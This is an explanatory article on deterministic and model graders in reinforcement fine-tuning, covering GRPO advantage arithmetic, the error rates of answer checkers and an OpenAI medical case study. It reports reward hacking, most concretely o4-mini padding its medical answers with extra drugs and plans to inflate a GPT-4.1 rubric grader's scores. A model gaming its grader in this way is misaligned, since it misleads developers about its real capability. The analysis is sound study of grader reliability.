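# Model-Based and Deterministic Graders in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning: When Semantic Scoring Is Worth Its Cost and Noise

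## How a grader steers reinforcement fine-tuning

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) trains a language model further on a particular job, such as answering security questionnaires, extracting fields from contracts or calling a company's internal tools. In the more familiar supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers that someone else wrote. In RFT, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Research papers often call the grader a verifier, and Amazon's documentation calls it a reward function.

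There are two broad kinds of grader. A deterministic grader is fixed code that gives the same answer the same score every time. A model grader is a second language model that reads the answer and judges its meaning. Code is cheap to run, but it can check only what someone has written as a rule. A model can assess an explanation or a summary, but every score costs money and some scores will be wrong. The choice matters a great deal because the scores are the training algorithm's only information about what the designer wanted.

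### The training loop

OpenAI's guide to its RFT service, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, works through an example about a fictional firm called Copernicus. The model answers questions about the firm's security from an internal document. Each answer has one field for a label, which must be "yes", "no" or "needs review", and another for a short explanation. One question is whether the firm encrypts data in transit. The document covers encryption only for stored data, so the reference answer, which a grader compares the model's answer against, is "needs review".

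In a training step on that question, the policy (the model being trained) might produce several complete answers, say, eight. Each answer is called a rollout, and in a task with tools it includes the tool calls. The grader gives each rollout a numerical reward. The algorithm compares the eight rewards and updates the weights. Training then continues on other prompts until the data runs out or someone stops the job.

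Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his online textbook on post-training, writes the update as a product of two things:

change in weights ∝ Ψ × ∇ log π(answer | prompt)

The first factor, Ψ, is a single number for how good the answer was. The second is the direction in which to move the weights to make that answer more likely. A positive Ψ makes the answer more likely, and a negative Ψ makes it less likely. Many implementations treat the whole answer as one action, as Lambert notes, so a rollout with a dozen tool calls and several pages of reasoning still gets one number, with no indication of which step was responsible. Training setups often add a penalty for drifting too far from a frozen copy of the original model, but the grader affects training only through the sign and size of Ψ.

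### From rewards to advantages

A raw reward makes a poor Ψ. A score of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard question and dismal on an easy one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind most open reasoning models, gets around this by comparing each rollout with the others for the same prompt. It computes an advantage:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, gives the same formula but adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.

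Suppose three of the eight rollouts on the encryption question carry the correct label, "needs review", and five carry "yes". The grader gives 1 for a matching label and 0 otherwise. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), about 0.484. Each correct rollout therefore gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about −0.77. The upward and downward pushes always sum to zero.

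The size of a rollout's advantage depends on how rare success is. If one rollout in eight is correct, it gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. If seven are correct, they get +0.38 each and the one failure gets −2.65.

If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the prompt, and the computing time spent on the rollouts is wasted. If the policy gets a question right with probability p on each independent try, the chance of this is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is under 1% when p is 0.5, but 43% when p is 0.9 and 66% when p is 0.05. OpenAI therefore warns that RFT cannot improve a model that has a 0% success rate on a task or already has the maximum score. Some training software discards such groups. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo*, the reference page for part of an open training library, lists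 a sampling function that selects only prompts whose rewards have a non-zero standard deviation.

When the rewards in a group are almost equal, the formula can turn a tiny difference into a large advantage, because it divides by the spread and so ignores the scale of the rewards. Suppose a model grader scores eight answers of the same quality, giving seven of them 0.80 and one, by chance, 0.81. The answer scored 0.81 gets an advantage of about +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer among seven failures would get. A model grader can easily make this kind of error even on identical answers, which fixed code always scores the same. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers another open library, describes a setting that switches the division off, partly because dividing may bias training by the difficulty of the question. With the division off, the advantage in this example would be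 about 0.009, but the size of the updates would then depend on the raw scale of the rewards.

### False positives, false negatives and reward hacking

So far the grader has been right every time. Graders make two kinds of mistake, and the encryption question can show both.

A false positive is a bad rollout that the grader accepts. For example, if one of the three "needs review" rollouts comes with an explanation that invents a data breach, a grader that compares only labels still gives it full marks, and it gets the same +1.29 as an honest answer. A false negative is a good rollout that the grader rejects. If the policy writes "Needs Review" and the comparison is case-sensitive, the reward is 0, and training makes a correct answer less likely.

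The false-positive rate is the share of bad rollouts that the grader accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of good rollouts that it rejects. Two related measures turn up constantly in the literature. Recall is the share of good rollouts that the grader accepts, so it equals one minus the false-negative rate. Precision is the share of accepted rollouts that really are good. (All of these need a yes-or-no verdict. For a grader that gives scores between 0 and 1, somebody has to pick a cut-off first.)

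Precision depends on how good the policy is as well as on the grader. Suppose a grader with both error rates at 10% scores 1,000 rollouts, of which 400 are good. It accepts 360 good ones and 60 bad ones, for a precision of 86%. On a hard task where only 50 of the 1,000 are good, the same grader accepts 45 good rollouts and 95 bad ones. Precision falls to 32%, so most of the rollouts it rewards are bad. Precision measured on one model's answers may therefore be a poor estimate for another model, or for the same model later in training.

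Real graders tend to make one kind of error more than the other. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers of mathematical answers almost never accept a wrong answer but reject a fair number of correct ones, with a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall of only 0.86 to 0.93.

What counts as "bad" depends on what the designer wanted. If the aim is sound reasoning, a correct label reached by a guess is a false positive, even though no string comparison could detect it. The Copernicus task is vulnerable to such guesses because it has only three possible labels. Blind guessing is right a third of the time, which is hardly worse than the three in eight above. OpenAI advises making tasks "guess-proof", for instance by splitting classes into subclasses or by turning a multiple-choice question into an open one, though open answers are hard to grade with code.

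Reward hacking is a rise in the trained reward without a matching rise in what the designer wanted. Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a tool call that is wrong in meaning but still passes the grader's pattern check. Reward hacking usually exploits false positives triggered by some feature of the answer that the policy can learn to produce. If a grader wrongly rewards answers that open with a certain phrase, for example, each error makes the phrase more common and further errors more likely. The policy can't learn to exploit errors that occur at random. According to OpenAI's *Graders*, the sign of reward hacking is a model that scores highly on the model grader but poorly with human experts.

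### Five types of grader

The set of graders in OpenAI's documentation is a convenient catalogue, since Microsoft copied it almost unchanged.

- A string check compares the answer with a reference, either for an exact match or for containing it, and returns 0 or 1.
- A text similarity grader measures how closely the wording resembles a reference text, using an established formula such as BLEU or ROUGE, and returns a number between 0 and 1.
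- A Python grader runs a function that the user has written, which can compute any score it likes from the answer and the stored data.
- A score model grader sends the answer to another language model, with instructions for judging it, and takes back a number.
- A multigrader combines the scores of several other graders through an arithmetic formula.

The first three are deterministic. The Copernicus example uses a multigrader because only half the answer suits grading by code. A string check grades the label, GPT-4o scores the explanation from 0 to 1, and each counts for half of the total score. The instructions to GPT-4o include scored sample answers, in which an explanation that assumes encryption in transit without confirmation gets 0.5 and one that makes up details gets 0.

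With those values, we can go through the eight rollouts again. Two have the right label and a sound explanation, one has the right label but cites the invented breach, and five answer "yes" based on an assumption.

| Rollouts | Reward, label only | Advantage | Reward, label and explanation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 with right label, sound explanation | 1 | +1.29 | 1.00 | +1.68 |
| 1 with right label, invented explanation | 1 | +1.29 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
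| 5 with wrong label, unconfirmed assumption | 0 | −0.77 | 0.25 | −0.69 |

Under the string check alone, training reinforces the fabrication as strongly as the honest answers. When the score also includes a semantic grade for the explanation, training barely reinforces the fabrication and reinforces the honest answers more strongly. This requires eight GPT-4o calls for one prompt, each including the whole security document, and it works only if GPT-4o spots the fabrication. If GPT-4o gives that explanation full marks, the advantages return to +1.29 and −0.77, and the spending on those calls has no benefit for this prompt.

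### Where these graders are available

OpenAI is winding down fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026 it stopped organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job from creating one, and on 2 July it did the same for those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers lose the ability to create jobs on 6 January 2027. RFT looks likely to end sooner, because the RFT guide supports only o4-mini, and OpenAI's *Deprecations*, as it stood in August 2026, scheduled that model and its fine-tuned versions for shutdown on 23 October. All nine models that OpenAI allows as score model graders were also scheduled for shutdown, four on 23 October, one on 11 December and four on 14 January 2027. It will soon be impossible to rerun an old job with the same model grader, whereas a Python grader is a text file that will run anywhere.

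Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's cloud platform for AI models, is the nearest replacement. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists the same five grader types, plus an endpoint grader, in private preview, that calls a scoring service run by the customer. Foundry supports fine-tuning of o4-mini, and of GPT-5 by invitation only. Under the schedule Microsoft had posted by June 2026, the base o4-mini retires on 16 October 2026, after which only existing customers can train it, until at least 16 April 2027. Every model that Microsoft has named as a grader is also scheduled to retire by mid-October 2026, so a customer planning to use a model grader there should first check which ones are still available.

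In Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's equivalent, the customer instead supplies the grader as a Lambda function, a small program that runs on Amazon's servers. For Amazon's own Nova models, AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models* also describes a ready-made option in which the customer picks a hosted model as judge and writes its instructions. In February 2026 Amazon extended the service to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) announced. For those models, AWS's *Setting up reward functions for open-weight models* describes only the Lambda route, but the function can call a judge model, so the ready-made option is mostly a convenience.

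People with their own hardware can avoid these retirement dates. In Hugging Face's TRL library, the grader is an ordinary function that the user passes to the trainer, and the quick-start example uses a ready-made accuracy check. NVIDIA's NeMo RL also implements GRPO.

### When is it worth judging meaning?

Microsoft recommends deterministic graders by default because they are faster, cheaper and more reproducible. It suggests model graders for open-ended output, for partial credit on several qualities at once, and for tool calls whose correctness depends on context. OpenAI suggests a model judge "when code falls short". Neither company explains how to tell when code is inadequate enough that a model grader is the better choice. They also differ somewhat on what RFT is for. OpenAI's guide includes style among the things RFT can train, while Microsoft's post calls RFT a poor fit for style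 or tone, despite earlier naming tone as a reason to use a model grader.

On some tasks, a model grader is clearly not worth its cost and errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with known answers, in which a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model grading the same benchmark rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, and it cost more. Mathematics with a known final answer is, however, about the easiest case for a deterministic grader. String comparison can't determine whether the Copernicus explanation is true to the security document, so a model grader with a substantial error rate may still be better there than a deterministic one that ignores the explanation. Whether it is better depends on how much of the designer's aim the code misses, how often and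 in which direction the model errs, and above all whether the policy can learn to cause those errors.

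## One medical task scored by three graders

OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), a worked example for developers, describes training o4-mini on a small medical task with three graders in turn. With a code grader, the reward stayed flat. OpenAI found that grader inadequate and turned to a model grader, but o4-mini learned to pad its answers. With a second model grader, it gained about five points on a test, though it's doubtful how much of that gain came from better medical answers. OpenAI has since retired o4-mini, so nobody can repeat the training, but the code, the grading instructions and many of the scores are public, and much of the arithmetic can still be checked by hand.

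### The questions

The policy reads a short description of a patient and answers a question about it. The prompt requires exactly one phrase, in lowercase, with no explanation. OpenAI filtered a public dataset to the 9,169 questions that open with a patient's age, then randomly picked 100 for training and another 100 for testing. Each question has a short reference answer, such as "aspirin" or "acute rheumatic fever".

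The questions were originally multiple-choice, although OpenAI describes them as real-world transcripts in which a physician summarises a case. *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (2024) prints the instructions for having a language model rewrite each one as an open question with a concise standard answer. In a multiple-choice question, the right answer only has to be better than the other options. Without the options, there may be several good answers, and there are certainly several ways to word each one. One reference answer begins "heterograft application with sutures to secure it in place" and goes on to specify daily washes and no dressing. It reads like an old exam option, and a model that hasn't seen the options is very unlikely to produce it.

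### The string grader

The first grader was a few lines of Python:

reward = 0.85 × token-set similarity + 0.15 × exact match

Exact match is 1 if the answer matches the reference answer character for character and 0 otherwise. Token-set similarity comes from RapidFuzz, an open-source library for comparing strings. It measures how well the sets of words in the two texts agree, ignoring order and repetition. If the texts have no words in common, it instead measures how many letters they share in the same order. OpenAI added this softer measure because a correct answer can be worded in several ways, and gave the example of "gouty arthritis" for "gout".

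Here are the formula's scores for some pairs. OpenAI published most of them, and those for gout and the carotid test come from applying the formula.

| Answer | Reference answer | Same in substance? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| enveloped double stranded linear dna virus | double-stranded, enveloped dna virus | yes | 0.85 |
| gallstone ileus | gall stone ileus | yes | 0.82 |
| carotid duplex ultrasound | carotid doppler | nearly | 0.55 |
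| hypopituitarism | pituitary adenoma | no | 0.48 |
| gouty arthritis | gout | nearly | 0.36 |
| acute rheumatic fever | postinfectious glomerulonephritis | no | 0.22 |

The grader handles the gout example badly. "Gout" and "gouty arthritis" share no whole word, so the similarity is twice the four shared letters divided by the 19 characters in both strings, or 0.42, and the reward is 0.36. "Hypopituitarism", which is a hormone deficiency rather than a tumour, gets 0.48 because it shares a long run of letters with "pituitary adenoma".

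Token-set similarity also has a loophole. According to RapidFuzz's documentation, two texts get the maximum score when one contains all the words of the other, whatever else the longer one says. The first row of the table is a harmless case, in which the answer has every word of the reference answer plus "linear". But if the reference answer is "aspirin", then "aspirin, heparin, warfarin or surgery" also gets a similarity of 1, and a reward of 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85. The answer can also be the shorter text. "Carotid" alone would get 0.85 against "carotid doppler", well above the 0.55 for an answer that names practically the same test.

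Before training, o4-mini averaged between 0.57 and 0.59 on the training questions in three runs. The larger model o3 scored only slightly higher, at 0.59 to 0.62. When OpenAI trained o4-mini on this grader, the reward stagnated, which OpenAI attributes to a signal that "wasn't rich enough". The table suggests a more specific reason. When several rollouts for a question mean the same thing, their advantages depend on which one is spelled most like the reference answer, and learning the preferred spelling for one question helps little with the next.

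Padding could still have raised the reward substantially, since 0.85 is far above the starting average, but OpenAI reports no padding at this stage. This is possibly because an exact answer scores 1.00 under this grader, so padding helps only when the policy is unlikely to produce the exact wording. The policy also has to produce a padded answer by chance before training can reinforce it, and the prompt discourages padding.

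### A model grader with an additive rubric

OpenAI then replaced the code with GPT-4.1, which received the reference answer, the policy's answer and a rubric. It didn't receive the question, so it had no way of telling whether an addition to the answer was appropriate for the patient. The rubric has five items, and GPT-4.1 was to add up the points for every item that applied:

- exact lexical match, +0.15
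- clinical synonym, +0.35
- same disease family, +0.35
- partial term overlap, +0.15
- completely unrelated, −0.10

OpenAI had o3 check whether GPT-4.1 gave higher scores to better answers, and revised the grader until the two models agreed. The answers used in the check came from the untrained o4-mini and were mostly short.

During training, scores rose, sometimes by 20 to 30 points out of 100, because the policy had started padding its answers with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans. It was not getting better at medicine. Where the reference answer was "aspirin", the policy's answer included "chewable aspirin 325 mg stat plus nitroglycerin". Where the reference was "continue unfractionated heparin", the policy wrote "begin warfarin therapy and continue unfractionated heparin for ≥5 days", followed by a target for a blood test. The second answer adds warfarin, which the reference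 doesn't mention.

OpenAI doesn't print GPT-4.1's workings for these answers, but adding up the rubric shows how padding could pay. Take the aspirin question, and suppose that GPT-4.1 reads the items literally, so that a word is not a synonym of itself:

| Rubric item | "aspirin" | Padded aspirin answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact lexical match | 0.15 | 0 |
| Clinical synonym | 0 | 0.35 |
| Same disease family | 0.35 | 0.35 |
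| Partial term overlap | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Total | 0.65 | 0.85 |

On this reading, the perfect answer gets 0.65 and the padded one gets 0.85. The four positive items add up to 1, so an answer can get full marks only if it counts as both an exact match and a synonym. A more generous judge would also give "aspirin" the synonym points, for a total of 1.00, and padding would gain nothing on that question. But padding would still help whenever the policy was unsure. An answer that names the wrong disease from the right family gets 0.35. If the policy adds a few related terms, one may overlap with the reference answer, for another 0.15, and one may be a synonym, for another 0.35. The rubric takes no points off for the terms that miss. Its only deduction is for completely unrelated answers, and an answer that covers more is less likely to be completely unrelated.

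OpenAI blames the inflated scores on lexical similarity. The two lexical items are worth 0.30 together, so they could account for the rise, but the synonym item is worth more than both and is just as open to padding. The length of the answer set these errors off, so training made them more frequent. The o3 check had little chance of catching this, because the untrained model rarely wrote such answers. (Controlled studies of this kind of exploitation come later.)

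### A model grader with six levels

For the third grader, OpenAI kept GPT-4.1 and rewrote its instructions, this time testing them with o3 on the padded answers from the failed run as well as on ordinary ones. GPT-4.1 now had to assign each answer to one of six levels of clinical closeness:

| Level | Relation to the reference answer | Clinical similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | same concept or accepted synonym | 1.00 |
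| 2 | same concept, harmless modifier differs | 0.85 |
| 3 | same disease or drug family, wrong subtype | 0.45 |
| 4 | same organ system, different disease or treatment | 0.30 |
| 5 | partial overlap in mechanism only | 0.10 |
| 6 | unrelated or nonsensical | 0.00 |

The score is then

score = 0.90 × clinical similarity + 0.10 × lexical similarity − 0.05 if a critical modifier is missing

except that level 6 always gets 0. Because an answer belongs to only one level, it can no longer collect points from several items at once. Lexical similarity is one minus the number of single-character edits needed to turn one string into the other, divided by the length of the longer string.

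In one of the seven worked examples in the instructions, the reference answer is "beta-thalassemia major", a serious blood disorder, and the policy answers "beta-thalassemia minor", a mostly benign one. That answer is level 3, and OpenAI puts the lexical similarity at 0.83, so the score is 0.90 × 0.45 + 0.10 × 0.83 = 0.488. The string grader would have given a much higher score because most of the letters match.

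In another example, the reference answer is "acute pancreatitis" and the policy leaves out "acute". OpenAI calls this level 2, with a lexical similarity of 0.78, and calculates 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.78 = 0.843. But the same instructions list "acute" as a critical modifier, so the score should be 0.05 lower, at 0.793. The instructions are inconsistent, because the definition of level 2 gives "acute" as an example of a harmless modifier. The lexical similarity is also wrong. Removing "acute" and the space takes six edits out of 18 characters, which gives 0.67 and a final score of 0.782. GPT-4.1 has to estimate such figures because it can't run code in this setup, and the example it is given contains two mistakes. A Python grader would calculate the lexical part exactly and for free.

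These slips move the score by only a few hundredths. The treatment of long answers is a more serious problem, because only the lexical term depends on length, and it adds at most 0.10. After training, the policy answered one question with "acute rheumatic fever due to group a streptococcal pharyngitis mediated by type ii hypersensitivity". The reference answer was "acute rheumatic fever". If GPT-4.1 puts this at level 1, the score is 0.90 + 0.10 × 21/99, or about 0.92. The string grader gave it 0.85, so the new formula penalizes padding less. A larger penalty depends on GPT-4.1 choosing a lower-scoring level, but its instructions have no rule about extra content. The closest guidance is a worked example that gives "riboflavin deficiency" level 2 when the reference answer is "riboflavin", although one is an illness and the other a vitamin.

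### Did the model get better at medicine?

OpenAI trained o4-mini on the third grader for five passes through the 100 questions. It then used the same grader to score three sets of answers to the test questions from each model:

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini before training | 0.675 | 0.676 | 0.649 | 0.667 |
| o4-mini after training | 0.721 | 0.713 | 0.724 | 0.719 |
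| o3, not trained on the task | 0.649 | 0.672 | 0.714 | 0.678 |

The gain is 5.3 points, and the worst run after training beat the best run before it. That's encouraging, but the test has only 100 questions. Three runs of o3 differed by up to 6.4 points even though the model hadn't changed. OpenAI doesn't report how much the gain varied from question to question. If the standard deviation was 25 points, which is plausible for scores like these, the standard error would be 2.5 points and the 95% confidence interval would run from just above zero to about ten points.

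A bigger problem is that OpenAI used the same grader to train the model and to measure its improvement. The second grader's scores rose by more than this while the answers got worse, so a higher score from the training grader is not enough to show that the model improved. OpenAI concedes that some verbosity "crept in despite mitigations". It prints five consecutive test answers from the trained model, and three of them include an explanation, which the prompt forbids.

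The scores printed beside those five answers seem to come from the wrong grader. OpenAI attributes them to the third grader, which it says "dings longer answers". But that grader rounds to three decimals, and one of the scores is 0.5037037037037037. The string grader's formula gives exactly the printed scores for the rheumatic fever answer (0.85) and the carotid answer (0.5525). A histogram that OpenAI reads as evidence of "stronger medical reasoning" uses the same stored results, so it probably shows string scores too. The trained model's average, estimated from the midpoints of the histogram's bars, was about three points lower than the untrained model's. The string grader tracks meaning too poorly for this to prove that the answers got worse, but it removes one of the two pieces of evidence for the gain.

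The trained model also used more reasoning tokens, averaging 1,820 per question compared with 424 before training. OpenAI ran the untrained model only at medium reasoning effort, so a higher setting might have produced some of the five points without training.

The experiment also does not show that the third grader trained a better model than the string grader did. Testing that would require scoring the answers of the model trained on the string grader with the third grader or, better, scoring both models' answers with a grader that neither had trained on. OpenAI reports neither comparison.

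OpenAI says that review by domain experts is essential and that it used o3 as a stand-in. HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of health conversations, gives some reason to trust GPT-4.1 as a medical judge. It includes 29,511 cases in which physicians decided whether a response met a given criterion. On a measure of agreement with those physicians that runs from 0 to 1, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), close to the 0.709 originally reported. Physicians score only 0.672 against one another, according to *MeditronFO* (2026). But in HealthBench, GPT-4.1 sees the conversation and checks one written criterion at a time, and the responses don't come from a policy trained for five passes to raise GPT-4.1's scores. For OpenAI's task, physicians could have compared answers to the 100 test questions from before and after training, without knowing which was which, probably in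 a few hours.

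## Exact match and rule-based answer checking

OpenAI's medical questions were hard to grade with code because a correct answer could take dozens of forms. Code can do much better with labels, numbers and formulas. It can try to determine whether two answers are equivalent, rather than how similar their wording is, and return 1 or 0. These programs, called answer checkers, rarely accept a wrong number. But in one large test, popular ones rejected 5% to 22% of correct answers to mathematics questions and around half of correct answers to general-science questions. Some of these rejections are caused by differences as trivial as a full stop and take almost no effort to fix.

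### From rollout to verdict

The prompt specifies where the policy must put its final answer so that the checker can find it. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), the answer must go between "answer" tags, and the checker compares that text with the reference answer character for character. Mathematics prompts more often require the answer to be in a box, made with a command in LaTeX, the standard notation for typing formulas.

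Next, the checker extracts the answer. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, used to look only for the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), a model that ended with "So it's 1/9" or put its answer in a box got no credit. Math-Verify, the open-source checker that Hugging Face then adopted, accepts more answer formats. A copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms describes a list of search patterns ordered from the most specific answer format to the loosest. If a pattern matches in several places, the checker tries the last match first. Loose patterns catch answers that don't follow the requested format, but they can also extract the wrong number.

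The checker then normalises both answers, for example by removing spaces and final punctuation and converting capitals to lowercase. It would then accept the "Needs Review" answer to the encryption question. But every such rule discards information. Lowercasing makes CO (carbon monoxide) identical to Co (cobalt), and deleting commas turns the list "1,234" into a single number.

Finally, the checker compares the two answers. The simplest method compares them as strings. A numerical comparison computes both values and allows a small difference, up to a set tolerance. A symbolic comparison uses an algebra library, usually SymPy, to test whether two formulas are equivalent.

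| Reference answer | Policy's answer | Simplest comparison that accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| needs review | Needs Review. | string, after normalising |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | numerical |
| 1/3 | 0.333333 | numerical, with a tolerance |
| x(x + 1) | x² + x | symbolic |
| 180 minutes | 3 hours | none, unless the code converts units |

Deleting the units doesn't help with the last row, because 180 and 3 still don't match. It would also mark "3 minutes" as correct when the answer is "3 hours". Code can convert between units of time, but the same code won't recognise 45° as π/4.

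Symbolic comparison fails when the library can't read the notation. In one example from *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026), SymPy failed to match −4ni with −4in because one answer had the imaginary unit in upright type. In another, it failed to match two formulas that differed only in whether the counting variable was called n or m.

### How many correct answers do checkers reject?

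Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three checkers on answers to questions from four mathematics training sets. They used GPT-4o's judgments as the reference for which answers were correct, and on a sample of 1,000 these agreed closely with the judgments of two human annotators. The table gives each checker's recall, the share of correct answers it accepted, on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The last column is for a fifth dataset, which covers subjects such as physics and finance.

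| Checker | Math | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average of the four | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% | 47% |

Gupta and Joshi's figures for mathematics, including the precision of at least 99%, come from these tests. On general science, precision was still at least 98%. The average recall of 86% that Huang and colleagues highlight in their introduction is for Verl alone, which mostly matches strings. The other two interpret LaTeX and reject about half as many correct answers to the mathematics questions as Verl does. On general science, even the best of the three rejects 42% of correct answers.

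Recall also fell as the answering model got stronger. Math-Verify's recall averaged 92% on answers from two reasoning models and was higher on answers from weaker models. Huang and colleagues suggest that stronger models solve harder questions, whose answers are more complicated to compare. If so, a checker that works well on the untrained policy may reject more correct answers as the policy improves.

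Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, started from the rejected answers instead. A 7-billion-parameter model answered each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times, and they collected 226,000 boxed answers that a checker called Prime Verifier had rejected. Two language models then judged each one again, and it counted as correct only if both models accepted it. By this test, 87,000 of the rejected answers (38.5%) were correct. A manual review of 200 of these 87,000 found one mistake.

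The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, although the abstract of *TinyV* presents it as a share of all the model's responses. The false-negative rate is a share of the correct responses. The model gave four answers to each of 250,000 problems, or a million in total, so up to about 774,000 passed the checker. If nearly all of those were correct, the false-negative rate was 87,000 / (774,000 + 87,000), or about 10%, which is in line with the results for mathematics in the table.

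The rate was higher when Xu and colleagues trained on 5,000 difficult problems, where on average about 20% of all rollouts were correct answers that the checker rejected. Their selection method may have contributed, because they chose problems with low pass rates, and rejecting correct answers also lowers a problem's pass rate.

These errors tend to cluster by prompt. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures across eight rollouts for the same prompt, although the prompt's difficulty may explain part of that. If the reference answer has an unusual form, the checker may reject all eight rollouts, and the policy then learns nothing from a question it can already answer.

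### Testing a checker with rewritten answers

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested which answers a checker gets wrong without using a judge. Xin rewrote reference answers in ways that can't change their mathematical meaning and had the checker compare each rewrite with the original, so any rejection was an error. Rewrites that do change the meaning, such as adding 1 to a number, tested for false positives. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewriting to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checker configurations.

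The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites. Xin describes the inputs as identical, but scored each configuration only on the kinds of rewriting it is supposed to handle. The last column below also includes the other kinds, using Xin's published counts.

| Configuration | Accepted, of the kinds it claims to handle | Accepted, of all 31,266 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
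| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 87% |
| Cascade: string, then number, then symbolic | 87.3% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX (default) | 79.9% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | 42% |

The string normaliser loses its lead because it rejects every unreduced fraction and every rewritten set. It also rejected a quarter of the rewrites between fractions and decimals, such as 1/2 and 0.5. The cascade never rejected a correct answer that it could read, but it crashed or ran out of time on 12.7% of the rewrites. In training, a crash would normally receive a reward of 0, the same as a rejection.

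Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in Math-Verify's default configuration. It accepted ½ in LaTeX but rejected the same ½ followed by a full stop or a line break. Fixing only these failures would raise acceptance from 79.9% to 98.6%. The fix takes a few lines of code, and the improvement is much larger than most people could expect from a better algebra library.

These percentages don't measure the false-negative rate in training, because some kinds of rewriting are more common than others in real answers. For example, a policy that has to box its answer will rarely put a full stop inside the box. This is probably why Math-Verify accepts 80% of Xin's rewrites but 93% of the correct answers in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

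Xin also found that the cascade accepts answers that are off by one when the reference answer is 10,000 or more, because it allows a relative difference of 0.01%, the difference between 10,000 and 10,001. It accepted all 206 such answers and none of the 1,081 off-by-one answers with smaller references. The same tolerance is too strict to accept 0.333 for 1/3, which is off by 0.1%. Comparing whole numbers exactly and using a tolerance only for decimals would prevent the off-by-one false positives.

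### Fixing the format and the checker first

Repairing an answer checker can change scores substantially. When Hugging Face rescored 3,751 models on the leaderboard with Math-Verify, the average score on 1,324 difficult problems rose by 4.66 points. The scores of DeepSeek's models, which usually box their answers, almost tripled without any change to the models or their answers.

In training, the policy can also adapt to the checker. If some rollouts use the accepted format, only those earn a reward, and the format spreads. This works for boxes and tags, which are the same for every question, but less well when the accepted form depends on how someone wrote each reference answer, such as an interval or an inequality. Xu and colleagues found that the most common cause of false rejections was ordinary language in either the model's answer or the reference answer, followed by formatting and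 notation.

The designer can often avoid such variation by changing the question. With the instruction "Give the time in minutes, as a whole number", the grader no longer has to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". *DAPO* (2025) goes further and describes a set of 17,000 mathematics problems in which every answer is an integer. Where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, a language model rewrote the question to ask for a + b + c. This occasionally turns different answers into the same integer. For example, (1 + √5)/2 and (2 + √3)/3 both become 8.

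Training on problems with numerical answers can work nearly as well as training on problems with more complex answers. Aggarwal and colleagues generated problems on the same topics in three answer formats and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each. The model's average score across several benchmarks rose from 13.3 to 31.8 with complex mathematical answers, to 31.2 with numerical answers and to 25.2 with multiple choice. On the benchmark that requires complex answers, the model trained on numerical answers scored 2.3 points lower than the one trained on complex answers.

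Before paying for a model grader, it makes sense to read a sample of rejected answers, tighten the prompt, and fix the rules that cause most of the errors. A judge that rechecks only the rejected answers, covered in a later section, can handle the remaining errors. Neither better rules nor a judge will help if the reference answer is wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a sample of questions about writing database queries in which 62% had annotation errors.

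### Where rules are enough

Rules are usually enough to check labels from a fixed list, numbers with a stated unit and precision, product codes, dates in a set format, and multiple-choice letters. *StructVRM* (2025) describes a training system that uses exact match for multiple choice and other highly structured answers, and a model grader for the rest.

Another experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues shows that the case for rules weakens quickly as answers become more complex. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model once with Math-Verify as the grader and once with a large language model. On competition problems, which mostly have numerical answers, the average scores were 28.7 with Math-Verify and 30.5 with the language model. On problems with answers such as matrices, sets and piecewise functions, they were 16.3 and 31.8.

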